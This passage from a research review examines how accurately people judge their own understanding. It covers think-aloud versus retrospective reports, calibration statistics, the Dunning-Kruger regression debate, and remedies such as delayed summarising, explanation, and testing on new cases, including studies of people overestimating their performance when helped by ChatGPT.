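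The figure also leaves out what people failed to mention. If someone looked at 40 things and correctly named ten, all ten would match, and her report would look perfect despite omitting three-quarters of what she had looked at. The same applies to a study by Sharon McDonald and colleagues, in which only 2.4 percent of later statements were inaccurate when compared with what people had said while thinking aloud. People in that study said five times as much during the task, so their later reports could have contained few mistakes and still been very incomplete.

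Researchers can therefore use eye movements and earlier reports to detect some false claims about events, but these are much less useful for detecting a plausible but invented reason. None of the comparisons establishes that replay makes people's reasons more truthful, even where it clearly gets them to say more.

### Did anyone test understanding?

A few researchers have measured people's test performance as well as what they said. In *Talk It Out*, Schreurs, Vullers and colleagues (2025) gave ten biomedical students a demanding verbal selection test. Some thought aloud during the test, and the others reported their thinking afterwards. The students who thought aloud said more, explained their reasoning more clearly, found the method easier and more natural, and scored higher.

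With five students in each group, one or two strong ones could account for the higher scores, and Schreurs and colleagues treat the numbers as preliminary. But if talking did raise the scores, it would complicate the favourable verdict on thinking aloud, because having to talk might have partly produced the clear reasoning in those reports, and the students might have reasoned differently in silence.

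Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, came closer to measuring understanding. They gave advanced learners of English short texts with made-up words. Twenty-eight people thought aloud while reading, 28 had their eyes tracked, and 46 only read silently. Neither thinking aloud nor eye tracking affected how well people understood the texts, though thinking aloud slightly helped them recognize the made-up words later.

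This result is more informative than most findings of no effect because Godfroid and Spino added equivalence tests, in which researchers decide how small a difference would be negligible and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. An ordinary statistical test can miss a difference simply because too few people took part. Much of the research on thinking aloud lacks equivalence tests, so a finding of "no reliable difference" often leaves open whether thinking aloud had an effect.

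But Godfroid and Spino did not ask for reports afterwards, so their experiment can't show whether unaided recall or replay would have affected understanding differently. The same is true of Bannert and Mengelkamp's (2007) study of how thinking aloud and prompted reflection affect students' learning, *Assessment of metacognitive skills by means of instruction to think aloud*, because both activities take place during the task.

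None of these studies had people report by each method, rate their understanding and then take a test of it, so they can't show which method leads to the most accurate ratings. The method that produces the fullest reports may not produce the most accurate ratings, since watching a replay could raise or lower a person's rating.

Some evidence suggests that reporting during a task can affect how people judge themselves afterwards. In an experiment that Double and Birney describe, some people rated their confidence repeatedly while solving reasoning problems and others didn't. Everyone then judged how well they had done overall. Those who had rated their confidence judged their performance less accurately, and their judgments stayed closer to what they had predicted before they started. This suggests that the ratings had drawn their attention to what they already believed about themselves and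 away from how the task was going. Rating one's confidence differs from thinking aloud, and overall performance isn't the same as understanding, but the result is a reason to check whether a reporting method changes people's ratings as well as what they say about their thoughts.

The evidence supports the following rough guide to choosing a method. Some of the possible additions are risks that researchers have good reason to expect but have not measured.

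| Method | What it captures best | What it tends to lose | What it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Small steps, and things people notice in passing | Thoughts too quick to put into words, or that come when the task is too hard to keep talking | Extra time, and better or worse performance on some tasks, especially if people have to explain themselves |
| Unaided recall | Conclusions and main results | Most small steps and passing observations | General habits or plausible reasons in place of particular memories |
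| Recall with the original problem in view | More of the steps than unaided recall | Much of what people noticed, and wrong turns that the problem doesn't bring to mind | Steps that people work out again while reporting |
| Replay of a screen or video recording | The order of events, and thoughts connected with visible actions | Thoughts that left no visible trace | Actions and reasons that people infer from the recording, and hindsight about the outcome |
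| Replay with eye movements | Actions, strategies and comments on one's own progress | Principles behind the actions, and much of what people noticed when they looked | Reasons for glances that had none, and new thoughts from seeing the material again |

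## How closely self-reports match tests of understanding

The woman who taught her friend a board game rates her understanding of the rules at six out of seven, then gets 12 of 20 quiz questions right. Her rating is about 86 percent of the maximum and her quiz score is 60 percent, but this gap doesn't by itself show that she overrated herself, because she never predicted her quiz score. She may have meant that she knows enough to play, or that she knows more than most beginners do.

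To call a rating too high, a researcher needs a criterion test and a scale on which the rating and the test score mean the same thing, and a seven-point rating comes with neither. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023) compares such ratings to the 0-to-10 scale patients use to rate their pain. The numbers put answers in order, but nobody has established that the step from two to three is as large as the step from six to seven. If people rated their height from one to seven, a researcher could also ask for it in centimetres and work out what each step meant, but people have no comparable figure in mind for how well they understand something.

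Researchers can avoid the problem by asking people how many questions they got right, or what percentage of other people they outperformed. They can also have judges score explanations on the same scale that people use to rate themselves, as Körner and colleagues did. In this respect, understanding is easier to study than traits such as honesty or attractiveness, on which people also rate themselves (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019).

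Whether people appear to overestimate or underestimate themselves can depend on the scale used. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) had 151 students and graduates solve visual puzzles and then judge their performance. On average, people placed themselves at the 58th percentile, although the average percentile in any group is about 50. They also estimated their score on a scale where 0 meant guessing and 100 meant perfect. Their average estimate was 62, but their average score was 77.5. They may have underestimated their scores because they didn't realize how much they had improved with practice.

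The test must also cover what people had in mind when they rated themselves. Shiffrin and colleagues imagine four scientists studying how monarch butterflies migrate thousands of miles over four generations. One asks why the journey takes several generations, another asks which cues the butterflies use to navigate, a third asks how they pass on the location, and the fourth asks how the signals work at the molecular level. Any of them could fail a test on another's question without having overrated her understanding of her own question.

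### Bias, absolute error and relative accuracy

Suppose a student rates her understanding of five topics by estimating her test score on each, from 0 to 100:

| Topic | Rating | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tides | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| Vaccines | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Inflation | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| Refrigerators | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| Earthquakes | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| Average | 70 | 45 | +25 |

Her bias is her average rating minus her average score, or 70 − 45 = +25. Her absolute error is the average size of the differences between her rating and score on each topic, ignoring their sign, which is also 25 because she overrated every topic. If she had overrated one topic by 30 points and underrated another by 30, the two would cancel out in the bias but not in the absolute error.

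Relative accuracy, which neither measure shows, is how well she knows which topics she understands best. Researchers often measure it with a statistic called gamma. To calculate it, they compare every pair of topics. A pair is concordant if she scored higher on the topic she rated higher, and discordant if she scored lower on it.

gamma = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

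Five topics make ten pairs. She rated tides above both vaccines and earthquakes but scored lower on tides than on either, and her ratings also put inflation and earthquakes in the opposite order from her scores. The other seven pairs are concordant, so gamma is (7 − 3) ÷ (7 + 3) = 0.4. A perfect ranking would give 1, a completely reversed one −1, and random ratings 0 on average.

Subtracting 25 from each of her ratings makes them 55, 45, 35, 65 and 25. Their average is now 45, the same as her average score, so the bias is gone. But the order of the ratings hasn't changed, so gamma is still 0.4. Her absolute error falls only to 10, because some ratings are now too low and others are still too high. If she used these lower ratings to decide what to revise, she would still revise earthquakes before tides, although she knows less about tides.

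Gamma leaves out tied pairs, which are common on a seven-point scale. With five topics, it is also a crude measure for one person, because ordering one more pair correctly would raise it from 0.4 to 0.6. Researchers therefore average it over many people.

### Ranking texts and ranking people

Researchers have studied relative accuracy most thoroughly in reading. A person reads several texts, predicts how well she will do on a test of each, and then takes the tests. *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) combined 94 studies covering 145 separate groups of readers. The average correlation between predictions and scores was 0.24 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26).

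If that figure were a gamma, readers would put about 62 of every 100 pairs of texts in the right order, compared with 50 by guessing. Some studies use an ordinary correlation instead, for which the figure would be slightly lower. Readers therefore have some idea of which texts they understood better, but not enough to rely on when deciding what to read again. The narrow interval is for the average, and the results of individual studies varied with the readers' education, the texts, when readers made their predictions and the kind of test question. Short tests may make readers look less accurate than they are, because a few lucky guesses can change which text gets the higher score.

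Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses, covering subjects from sport to medicine, to see whether people who give themselves higher ratings also perform better. The average correlation was 0.29. It was lowest for nonverbal skills, such as reading other people's expressions, at 0.09, and highest for language competence, at 0.63. Language learners constantly find out whether others understand them, but people seldom learn whether they were right to think someone was lying. Only one of the 22 meta-analyses concerned how much people thought they knew. Across its 137 studies, the correlation was 0.27.

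These correlations compare people with each other, so they can't be compared directly with Prinz and colleagues' figure, which compares texts within each reader. If a beginner rates their understanding higher than an expert does, comparing their ratings would wrongly suggest that the beginner understands more, even if each ranks their own topics perfectly.

Zell and Krizan also compared the correlations under different conditions:

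| What differed | Correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| When people rated themselves | Before the test: 0.27 | After the test: 0.29 |
| What they rated | A broad ability: 0.18 | A specific one: 0.28 |
| How familiar the task was | Unfamiliar: 0.26 | Familiar: 0.32 |
| How complex the task was | Highly complex: 0.20 | Simple: 0.32 |

People judged their own ability only slightly more accurately after a test than before it. Zell and Krizan suggest that people interpret the experience in light of what they already believe about themselves. Someone with a low opinion of her ability finds a test harder than someone with a high opinion, even if both get the same score. So someone who has just taught a game may rate her understanding of it little more accurately than she would have beforehand.

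The result for complexity is only weak evidence that people judge themselves worst on complex systems. It comes from two meta-analyses, one on memory and one on work performance, and Zell and Krizan didn't test whether the difference was statistically reliable. Performance on complex tasks is also harder to measure, which by itself would lower the correlation. Ten of the meta-analyses they reviewed gave results both with and without a correction for measurement error, and the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35.

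As with pilots' ratings of their situation awareness, a weak correlation doesn't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. Zell and Krizan make this point, but note that other research suggests people more often overrate themselves.

### Climate change, nutrition, poverty and medicines

In *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, Krauss and Colombo (2020) compared what people said they could explain with how they did on a test. They surveyed 918 people online in India, the United States and 52 other countries. One group of 311 first said whether they could explain each of four topics. For each topic, they then chose from three definitions and three explanations the ones they thought scientists most widely accept. Afterwards, they said again whether they could explain the topic.

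| Topic | Said they could explain it, before | Chose the correct explanation | Said they could explain it, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 71% | 41% | 70% |
| Healthy nutrition | 75% | 63% | 77% |
| Poverty | 66% | 60% | 76% |
| Effective medicines | 44% | 32% | 63% |

For every topic, more people said they could explain it than chose the correct explanation, with gaps of 6 to 30 percentage points. The true gaps could be wider, because a person guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. The group did no better than guessing on medicines.

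But the test has a serious weakness, because it can mark people wrong even when they understand the topic. The three explanations of healthy nutrition said, roughly, that it defends us against disease and ageing, that it supplies energy and building blocks for the body, and that we attain good health through a balanced diet. A dietitian might agree with all of them, but Krauss and Colombo counted only the last as correct because it matched the World Health Organization's account. Someone who chose another option may only have guessed wrong about which wording scientists prefer. A correct choice also doesn't prove that a person could explain the topic, since recognizing an explanation is easier than producing one.

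The survey gives better evidence that people's claims were a poor indicator of whether they knew the answer. Among people who failed to identify the correct definition or explanation, 76 percent still said they could explain climate change and 68 percent said the same about medicines, close to the percentages for everyone who answered the question.

Krauss and Colombo expected confidence to fall after the test, as it does when people try to explain a device. It fell slightly for climate change but rose for the other three topics, most of all for medicines, where people had done worst. Participants had only read and chosen explanations, without being told whether they were right, so the options may have made the topics feel more familiar. The question was also easier after the test. Participants first said whether they could explain what makes a medicine effective, and later whether they could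 explain what an effective medicine is, so some who changed their answer may have been right both times.

### Do the least skilled overrate themselves most?

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people with the least skill overestimate themselves the most. After a test of logical reasoning, the lowest-scoring quarter of their participants were at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. The highest-scoring quarter placed themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that the knowledge unskilled people lack is also what they would need to notice their mistakes. A person who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, can't tell that her sentence breaks them. According to *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Kruger and Dunning thought skilled people underestimate themselves because they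 wrongly assume that others did as well as they did.

The same pattern can appear when everyone judges themselves equally badly. Suppose people guess their percentile by starting from 65, because most people think they are a bit above average. They then move their guess up or down by 4 points for every 10 points that their real percentile is above or below 50. Everyone follows this rule, whatever their skill:

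| Group | Average real percentile | Average guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 12.5 | 50 | +37.5 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 60 | +22.5 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 70 | +7.5 |
| Highest quarter | 87.5 | 80 | −7.5 |

The lowest-scoring quarter overestimate themselves by far the most, and the highest-scoring quarter underestimate themselves a little, even though the groups don't differ in insight. People's guesses are only loosely tied to their performance, so they stay near the middle, a form of regression to the mean. The guesses also share a starting point that is too high, which makes the errors larger at the bottom than at the top. This optimism is well documented. In Krauss and Colombo's survey, for example, 71 percent of one group said they could explain climate change, but only 52 percent said the general public could.

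Luck on the test exaggerates the pattern further. Two people who would each get 10 out of 20 on an average day might both estimate 10. Suppose one has a bad day and scores 7, and the other has a good day and scores 13. A researcher who sorts people by these scores will count the first as less skilled and overrating herself by 3 points, and the second as more skilled and underrating himself by 3. Critics call this double-dipping, because the researcher uses one score both to sort people and to calculate their errors. *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021) notes that papers in leading journals had been making this regression argument for nearly twenty years.

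### What remains after the correction

If unskilled people have less insight into their ability than skilled people do, a graph of self-ratings against test scores should bend or show wider scatter among low scorers, rather than a straight line with even scatter. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for both patterns in 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took Raven's test of picture puzzles. The line was almost perfectly straight, and the scatter did not differ reliably across scores. They concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect may exist for some skills but is probably much smaller than earlier studies reported.

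Hiller objects to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the ratings. People marked one of 25 boxes, which were then converted to IQ scores from 40 to 160 in steps of five. Someone who marked box 20 therefore got a self-rated IQ of 135, higher than 99 percent of people. Hiller thinks that person probably meant she was smarter than about 80 percent of people, which would be an IQ of about 112. In his view, the conversion exaggerated the errors of people at the top and understated those of people at the bottom.

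The objection is a fair warning about turning boxes into IQ points, but it doesn't show the conclusion is false. Gignac and Zajenkowski checked the scatter around a line, and spreading the boxes evenly over a wider range doesn't affect those checks. The objection therefore works only if people used the boxes unevenly, with bigger steps near the ends. Hiller says he hasn't tested this and accepts that a straight line with equal scatter would count against the effect.

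McIntosh and colleagues sorted people by their scores on 48 puzzles and measured how far they misjudged their performance on another 90, to avoid using the same scores for both. The less skilled still overestimated themselves more, or underestimated themselves less, so luck on the test can't explain the whole pattern. People also rated how sure they were of their answer after each of the 90 puzzles, which gave a much more detailed picture of their insight than a single estimate of their performance at the end.

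People who solved fewer puzzles were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They used the information they had about as well as anyone else did, but they had less of it. They were also less confident than good performers. The worst performers were only slightly surer of their right answers than the best performers were of their wrong ones. In the statistical model, differences in performance produced the pattern, and differences in insight slightly reduced it.

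Defenders of the effect cite other evidence. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* points to two of Kruger and Dunning's follow-up studies and later work by Joyce Ehrlinger and colleagues as results that regression can't easily explain. A reply to the critics in The Psychologist mentions a 2021 study in which people who were bad at telling real news from fake showed little awareness of this and were the most willing to trust and share false stories. Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes research on reasoning, found the pattern in its own study but thought the usual interpretation might be wrong. It also says a 2024 paper by Gignac suggests that any real effect may be limited to a small number of people with very low IQ scores.

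The overestimates are real, though their cause is disputed. If a teacher asks students how well they understood a lesson, those who understood least will tend to overestimate their understanding the most, even if they have as much insight into it as the others. Regression to the mean explains most of this pattern well enough that the pattern alone is poor evidence of a double burden, in which people who understand less are also worse at judging how much they understand.

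McIntosh and colleagues allow, however, that incompetent people could be systematically confident when they have a mistaken idea of the task rather than a vague one. Someone who thinks a shop is fullest when people are entering fastest has an answer that seems right to her, whereas someone who can't see the rule in a picture puzzle knows she is guessing. Results from picture puzzles may therefore understate how much people overrate their understanding of mechanisms they misunderstand.

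### Judging work done with help

People can also overestimate their performance when they have help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school entrance test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They averaged about 13 correct answers, 3 more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by 4. This is a valid measure of bias because the estimates and the scores both count correct answers.

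The comparison group in that experiment came from someone else's study, so Fernandes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 452 people and their own comparison group, which worked without AI. They also offered extra money for accurate self-assessment. The results were similar, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

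Kruger and Dunning's pattern appeared in the earlier study without AI but disappeared among people using AI in the first experiment. Under the regression account, this may be because the help made people's scores more alike, so the errors in their self-estimates couldn't differ as much between the worst and best performers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers a related explanation for why people using AI misjudge themselves. People normally judge their competence partly by the work they produce, but with AI a beginner can produce work that looks like an expert's.

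The size of the bias also depends on how good the help is. If people who estimated 17 correct answers had used a better model and scored 17, their bias would have disappeared, even though they would have been no better at judging their own performance.

Fernandes and colleagues asked people how many problems they had solved, not how well they understood the reasoning. Measuring understanding would require testing people without the help. Fernandes's team cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which students with access to ChatGPT did 48 percent better on maths practice, but 17 percent worse than a control group in a later exam. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model didn't recognize that their performance had declined in an unaided exam. It adds that learners generally overestimate their understanding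 when they practise with support that they don't have in the test.

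## What makes self-reported understanding more accurate

Some remedies for inaccurate self-ratings lower people's ratings overall, which reduces bias. Others help people rank topics by how well they understand them, which improves relative accuracy. A remedy can also improve understanding itself. If a student studies until her scores match her ratings, the ratings become correct even though she is no better at judging her own understanding.

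Self-ratings of understanding can be accurate in two ways, and which one matters depends on what the rating is for. A student choosing what to revise tonight needs ratings that put her topics in the right order, from least to best understood. If she is deciding whether she can run a machine alone, she needs a rating that matches how well she actually understands it. Methods that improve one kind of accuracy often leave the other unchanged.

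### Judging from cues that also predict the test

Most of the remedies that improve relative accuracy come from research on reading. People judge how well they understand a text from cues such as how smoothly it read or how many of its phrases they remember. These cues can mislead, because someone can remember the words "antibody" and "memory cell" without grasping how a vaccine leads to either. Psychologists distinguish memory for a text's wording from a situation model, the reader's mental picture of what the text describes and how the parts of what it describes affect one another. Readers need the situation model to answer test questions that require them to draw conclusions. The usual explanation for the successful remedies is that they give readers another task that depends on the situation model, so readers can judge their understanding by how well they did the task.

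Keith Thiede, Mary Anderson and David Therriault (2003) had students read several texts. Some students listed keywords that captured the essence of each text right after reading it, some did so after a delay, and others listed none. All the students then rated their understanding of each text and took a test on it. The last column of the table converts the average gamma into the number of pairs of texts, out of 100, that students would put in the right order.

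| When students listed keywords | Average gamma | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.38 | 69 |
| Straight after reading | 0.29 | about 65 |
| After a delay | 0.70 | 85 |

A student who has just finished a text can list good keywords because she still remembers the wording. She can do this for every text, so she learns little about which ones she understood. After a delay, her memory of the wording has faded and she has to rely on what she understood. When the students then chose texts to reread and took another test, those who had listed keywords after a delay chose more effectively and scored higher. Ranking the texts more accurately by how well they understood them therefore led to better understanding once students could act on the ranking.

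Thiede and Anderson (2003) found the same pattern with summaries. In a later experiment with 87 students, they concluded that people who summarized after a delay based their ratings more on the gist of the text and less on details than those who summarized immediately. Thiede and other colleagues (2005) tested the delays in the keyword procedure separately. Only the delay between reading and listing the keywords mattered, so just waiting before rating oneself isn't enough.

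Explaining a text to oneself while reading it can make judgments of understanding more accurate, even without a delay before judging. Thomas Griffin, Jennifer Wiley and Thiede (2008) asked some readers to explain to themselves what each part of a text meant and how it fitted with the rest. These readers ranked their understanding of the texts more accurately than people who read everything twice. Rereading mainly helped people with less working memory or weaker reading skills, perhaps because they had been too busy following the text the first time to notice how well they understood it. Explaining also helped stronger readers, which would make sense if it gave them better cues about their understanding and not just more time.

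People can also judge themselves better if they know what the test will ask. In 2011, Thiede, Wiley and Griffin led 59 students to expect either questions about what the texts had said or questions that required inferences. All the students then took both kinds of test. They did better on the kind they had expected, and their ratings matched those scores more closely. Ordinary ratings may therefore be inaccurate partly because people are judging their readiness for a different test from the one the researcher has in mind.

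In a second meta-analysis from 2020, Prinz and her colleagues combined experiments on remedies of this kind and found a medium-sized improvement on average. That is a more realistic expectation than the jump to 0.70 in the keyword experiment. These remedies also don't necessarily reduce bias.

### A clear explanation can be false

People who rate their understanding after watching a video may rely on how clear the video seemed. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Christoph Kulgemeyer and Jörg Wittwer tested what happens when a clear video is wrong. They made two videos about force, each a little over two minutes long, with the same design, narrator and golf-ball example. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate, while the other presented the common misconception that moving objects store force and stop when it runs out.

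The researchers randomly assigned 149 future primary school teachers to one of the videos. The participants answered the same physics questions before and after watching, then rated whether the video was correct and easy to follow, whether they had understood the topic, and whether they needed further teaching.

| Measure | False video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ideas about force, before and after | 48% → 50% | 45% → 63% |
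| Misconceptions about force, before and after | 34% → 65% | 33% → 35% |
| Belief in having understood (1 is strongest, 5 is weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |

The two groups were about equally sure that they had understood, although one had mainly learned a misconception. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the false video to produce more confidence because it fits everyday experience, but the difference was far too small to be reliable. They acknowledge that students may have trusted the video partly because they saw it in a university study.

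This experiment suggests a limit to remedies based on better cues. Someone who believes that objects store force could summarize the false video fluently, even after a delay, and notice no gap in her understanding. To discover her mistake, she would need to make a prediction that turns out to be wrong or have someone correct her.

### Doing something after the video

Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether doing a task after watching a video makes people's self-assessments more realistic. Their seven-and-a-half-minute video explained that energy changes form, moves from place to place, becomes less useful and never disappears. In their first experiment, 88 students watched it and then spent up to half an hour applying these ideas to new cases: a car driving uphill with friction, and a wind turbine powering a lamp. Another 96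 students only watched the video.

The students who did the task lowered their average rating of their own understanding from 3.60 to 3.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was the strongest belief in having understood. The others had rated themselves 3.59. But the task didn't measurably improve knowledge, since the two groups scored 49 and 50 percent on a 20-question test.

It is less clear whether the task also made students better judges of their own understanding. The correlation between their ratings and test scores was 0.36 with the task and 0.21 without it. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer take this as a sign of greater accuracy, but with groups of this size, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Because students rated themselves on a five-point scale, it is also impossible to calculate how much bias the task removed. The researchers reasonably argue, however, that a lower rating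 is more realistic when people get only half the questions right.

The video-only group also rated itself only once that day, so the experiment can't show how much ratings would have fallen without a task. The rating questions changed after the task because those about the clarity of the video no longer made sense.

The second experiment helps with this problem by adding an easier task. Some students had to repeat the four ideas and the video's own examples, while others had to apply the ideas to the same new cases as before. Both groups rated themselves twice, using the same revised questions. The table gives their ratings, with test scores in brackets.

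| What students did | Before the video | After the video | After the task | About a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the ideas to new cases | (41%) | 3.57 | 3.21 (57%) | 3.10 (51%) |
| Repeated the video's content | (44%) | 3.70 | 3.53 (60%) | 2.92 (61%) |
| Only watched the video | (29%) | 3.57 (49%) | – | 2.49 (42%) |

Ratings fell by 0.36 points among students who worked on new cases and by 0.17 among those who repeated the video. This is the study's best evidence that new cases reveal gaps in understanding that repetition does not. Neither task clearly improved learning, as all three groups gained between 16 and 20 percentage points.

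The results after a month are harder to interpret. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer conclude that the tasks had a lasting benefit, because ratings and test scores were correlated among students who had done either task (r = 0.50) but not among those who had only watched (r = 0.03). But only about 30 students who had done a task and 17 who had not came back, too few for the difference between the correlations to be reliable. The students who had done no task gave the lowest ratings. The researchers suggest that these students judged themselves more critically because they had started out knowing more, but the study's figures show that these students had started out knowing less.

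Questions after a video can also improve learning without making people better at judging how much they have learned. In *Does watching an explainer video help learning with subsequent text?*, Krebs, Braschoß and Eitel had 133 students in Germany watch a video about test anxiety or read its script. About 40 percent then answered six questions, such as what causes test anxiety and what they had found difficult to understand. All the students said how confident they were that they could answer questions on a later test, read a textbook chapter on the subject and took the test.

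Answering the questions raised recall from 14.5 to 17.6 points out of 32 for students who had watched the video, but lowered it from 16.4 to 13.1 for students who had read the script. Answering them didn't reliably change how well students' confidence matched their scores.

The students underestimated themselves on average, whether or not they had answered the questions, contrary to what Krebs and colleagues had expected. One reason could be that they gave these ratings before reading the chapter, which taught them more. That can't be the whole explanation, because they underestimated themselves even more when they rated their confidence again after reading it. Also, a person who rates her confidence in being able to answer questions at 60 percent may not mean that she expects to get 60 percent of them right.

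Testing can sometimes improve both learning and people's judgment of what they know. Krebs and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Karl Szpunar and his colleagues tested students repeatedly during a video lecture. These students tended to overestimate or underestimate their knowledge less, and they did better on a later test. The Giessen students, by contrast, answered questions only at the end of their lesson.

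### How long a lower rating lasts

Wilson found that when people lower their ratings of their own understanding after explaining something, the ratings can stay partly lowered for a week. In her study, 133 students rated how well they understood 12 household devices, explained six of them, and came back seven to ten days later. She then asked them to rate their current understanding of each device rather than recall their earlier answer. She also removed ratings for any device that a student had looked up in the meantime.

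Ratings for the explained devices had risen only slightly by then. In the second session, students also rated six new devices, including a bicycle and a washing machine. Their ratings of the devices they were about to explain in that session averaged 3.13 for devices they had explained a week earlier, 3.04 for devices they had only rated, and 2.91 for new devices. These averages did not differ reliably.

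Wilson interprets this as a sign that the students' doubts had spread to devices they had not yet seen in the experiment. That is possible, since ratings for unexplained devices also fall within a single session. But only students who had been through the first session rated the new devices, so the new devices' low ratings may just mean that people find washing machines harder to understand than can openers.

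The experiment also had no group that rated the devices twice without explaining any. In Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's second experiment, the average rating among students who had only watched a video was more than a point lower a month later, though many had dropped out and the questions had changed. Time or repeated rating might therefore account for some of the lasting decrease that Wilson found.

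A second round of explaining lowered students' ratings again. Wilson describes the illusion as breaking to a greater degree than in the first session, but the second drops were small: d = 0.18 for devices students had explained before, 0.25 for those they had only rated, and 0.07 for new ones. These drops were smaller than those for most devices in her 2023 study with Marsh.

A rating that stays low isn't necessarily more accurate. Someone who can't explain a zipper may also lower her rating for toilets, which she has repaired several times. Her ratings might become less biased on average but less accurate in ranking which devices she understands best. Wilson did not test students' knowledge of the devices they hadn't explained, so her experiments can't show whether the lower ratings for those devices were justified.

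Feedback on people's self-judgments might carry over to other tasks more usefully than doubt does. Wilson and Marsh cite an experiment by Jason Carpenter and colleagues (2019) in which people were told how well their confidence matched their performance. They became better at judging themselves, including on a different kind of task. But Martin Rouy and colleagues (2022) argued that the way the experiment rewarded people could have produced the improvement, and they found no benefit from training when they corrected this. It is therefore doubtful that people can learn to judge themselves better in general.

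### Whether people change their minds about politics

If people hold strong opinions partly because they think they understand the issue, lowering their ratings of their own understanding should make them more moderate. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* reports three experiments on this idea. In the first, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, such as a national flat tax and sanctions on Iran, and explained how two of them would work. After the explanations, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

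Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance between a person's position and the middle of the scale, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who stated their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. The other 111 stated their position only after explaining, so they had no earlier answer to revise, and their average was 1.19. This suggests that the first group had not just moderated its answers to please the researchers.

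The second experiment compared 47 people who explained how policies work with 65 who gave reasons for their opinions. Only those who explained the policies became more moderate. Those who gave reasons also lowered their ratings of their understanding slightly, but mainly because some couldn't think of any. In the third experiment, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning for or against a policy. Among people with the strongest views, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

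In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343, after registering their plans in advance. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions did not become less extreme. None of the key effects was statistically significant, and only one passed a further check of whether it was large enough for the original, smaller study to have had a fair chance of detecting it.

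In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) even found that people who had set out their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions. In *I Know That I Know Nothing*, Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (2018) tested the related hope that doing so would make people less prejudiced against those they disagree with, and found no support for it in a preregistered experiment with 296 people.

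The replications were much bigger than the original study, so the original result was probably a fluke or a large overestimate, but the drop in self-rated understanding replicated well. People who discover that they can't explain a policy may keep their position on it because it rests on values or party loyalty. Fernbach and colleagues point out that people can give such reasons without knowing much about how a policy works. A student choosing which text to reread has no such commitments, which may be why better self-judgments did change what Thiede's students chose to study.

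### Asking someone who has just finished a task

Researchers have tested most of these remedies on readers, video viewers, or people rating their understanding of devices they hadn't just used. Applying them to someone who has just taught a game or run a simulation therefore requires some extrapolating.

Researchers should first ask people to rate how well they can explain a system's parts and steps. For example, a researcher could ask the woman who taught the board game how well she could explain, step by step, how a trade changes what each player can build. Experiments on wording and on photographs of exposed parts show that directing people's attention to mechanism lowers their first ratings. It is only an inference that this also brings ratings closer to test results, and that it works as well just after a task. The researcher should also say what kind of test will follow, which the experiment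 with 59 readers supports for texts.

She should then explain the rule in writing and rate herself again. Experiments clearly support expecting her rating to fall, at least on average. Keeping both ratings shows how much the attempt changed her mind, since the second alone can't show whether she had been overconfident. To find out how much of the fall came from explaining, the researcher should have other participants copy out a text between their two ratings instead. When there is no time for writing, people can consider whether they could explain the thing. Wilson and Marsh report that in experiments by Dan Johnson and colleagues, this lowered ratings less than writing did, and had a larger effect for complex devices such as vacuum cleaners than for simple ones such as Velcro.

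A researcher who also wants a retrospective report of the woman's thinking should collect it first, so that thoughts from the explanation don't get mixed in. This order is an inference from Ericsson and Simon's model.

Finally, she should predict what will happen in cases that did not come up during the task. She might say what a player can still build if nobody will trade wood, or, after running the sugar factory, what 900 workers would produce when output is 12,000 tons. Dienes and Fahey's volunteers often failed at levels of output they hadn't seen before, which is good experimental evidence that unfamiliar cases can separate understanding from remembered moves. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's results suggest that working on new cases also makes people more modest, but it is still an inference that this makes their ratings after a task more accurate.

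Before answering, she can estimate how many of, say, ten predictions she will get right, which lets the researcher calculate her bias. Predictions also reveal mistakes she doesn't notice. If she has the trading rule wrong, she may explain it smoothly and keep her rating at six, but her predictions will be wrong wherever the rule matters. The researcher should tell her the answers only after she has given her last rating, or that rating will partly reflect learning how she did.
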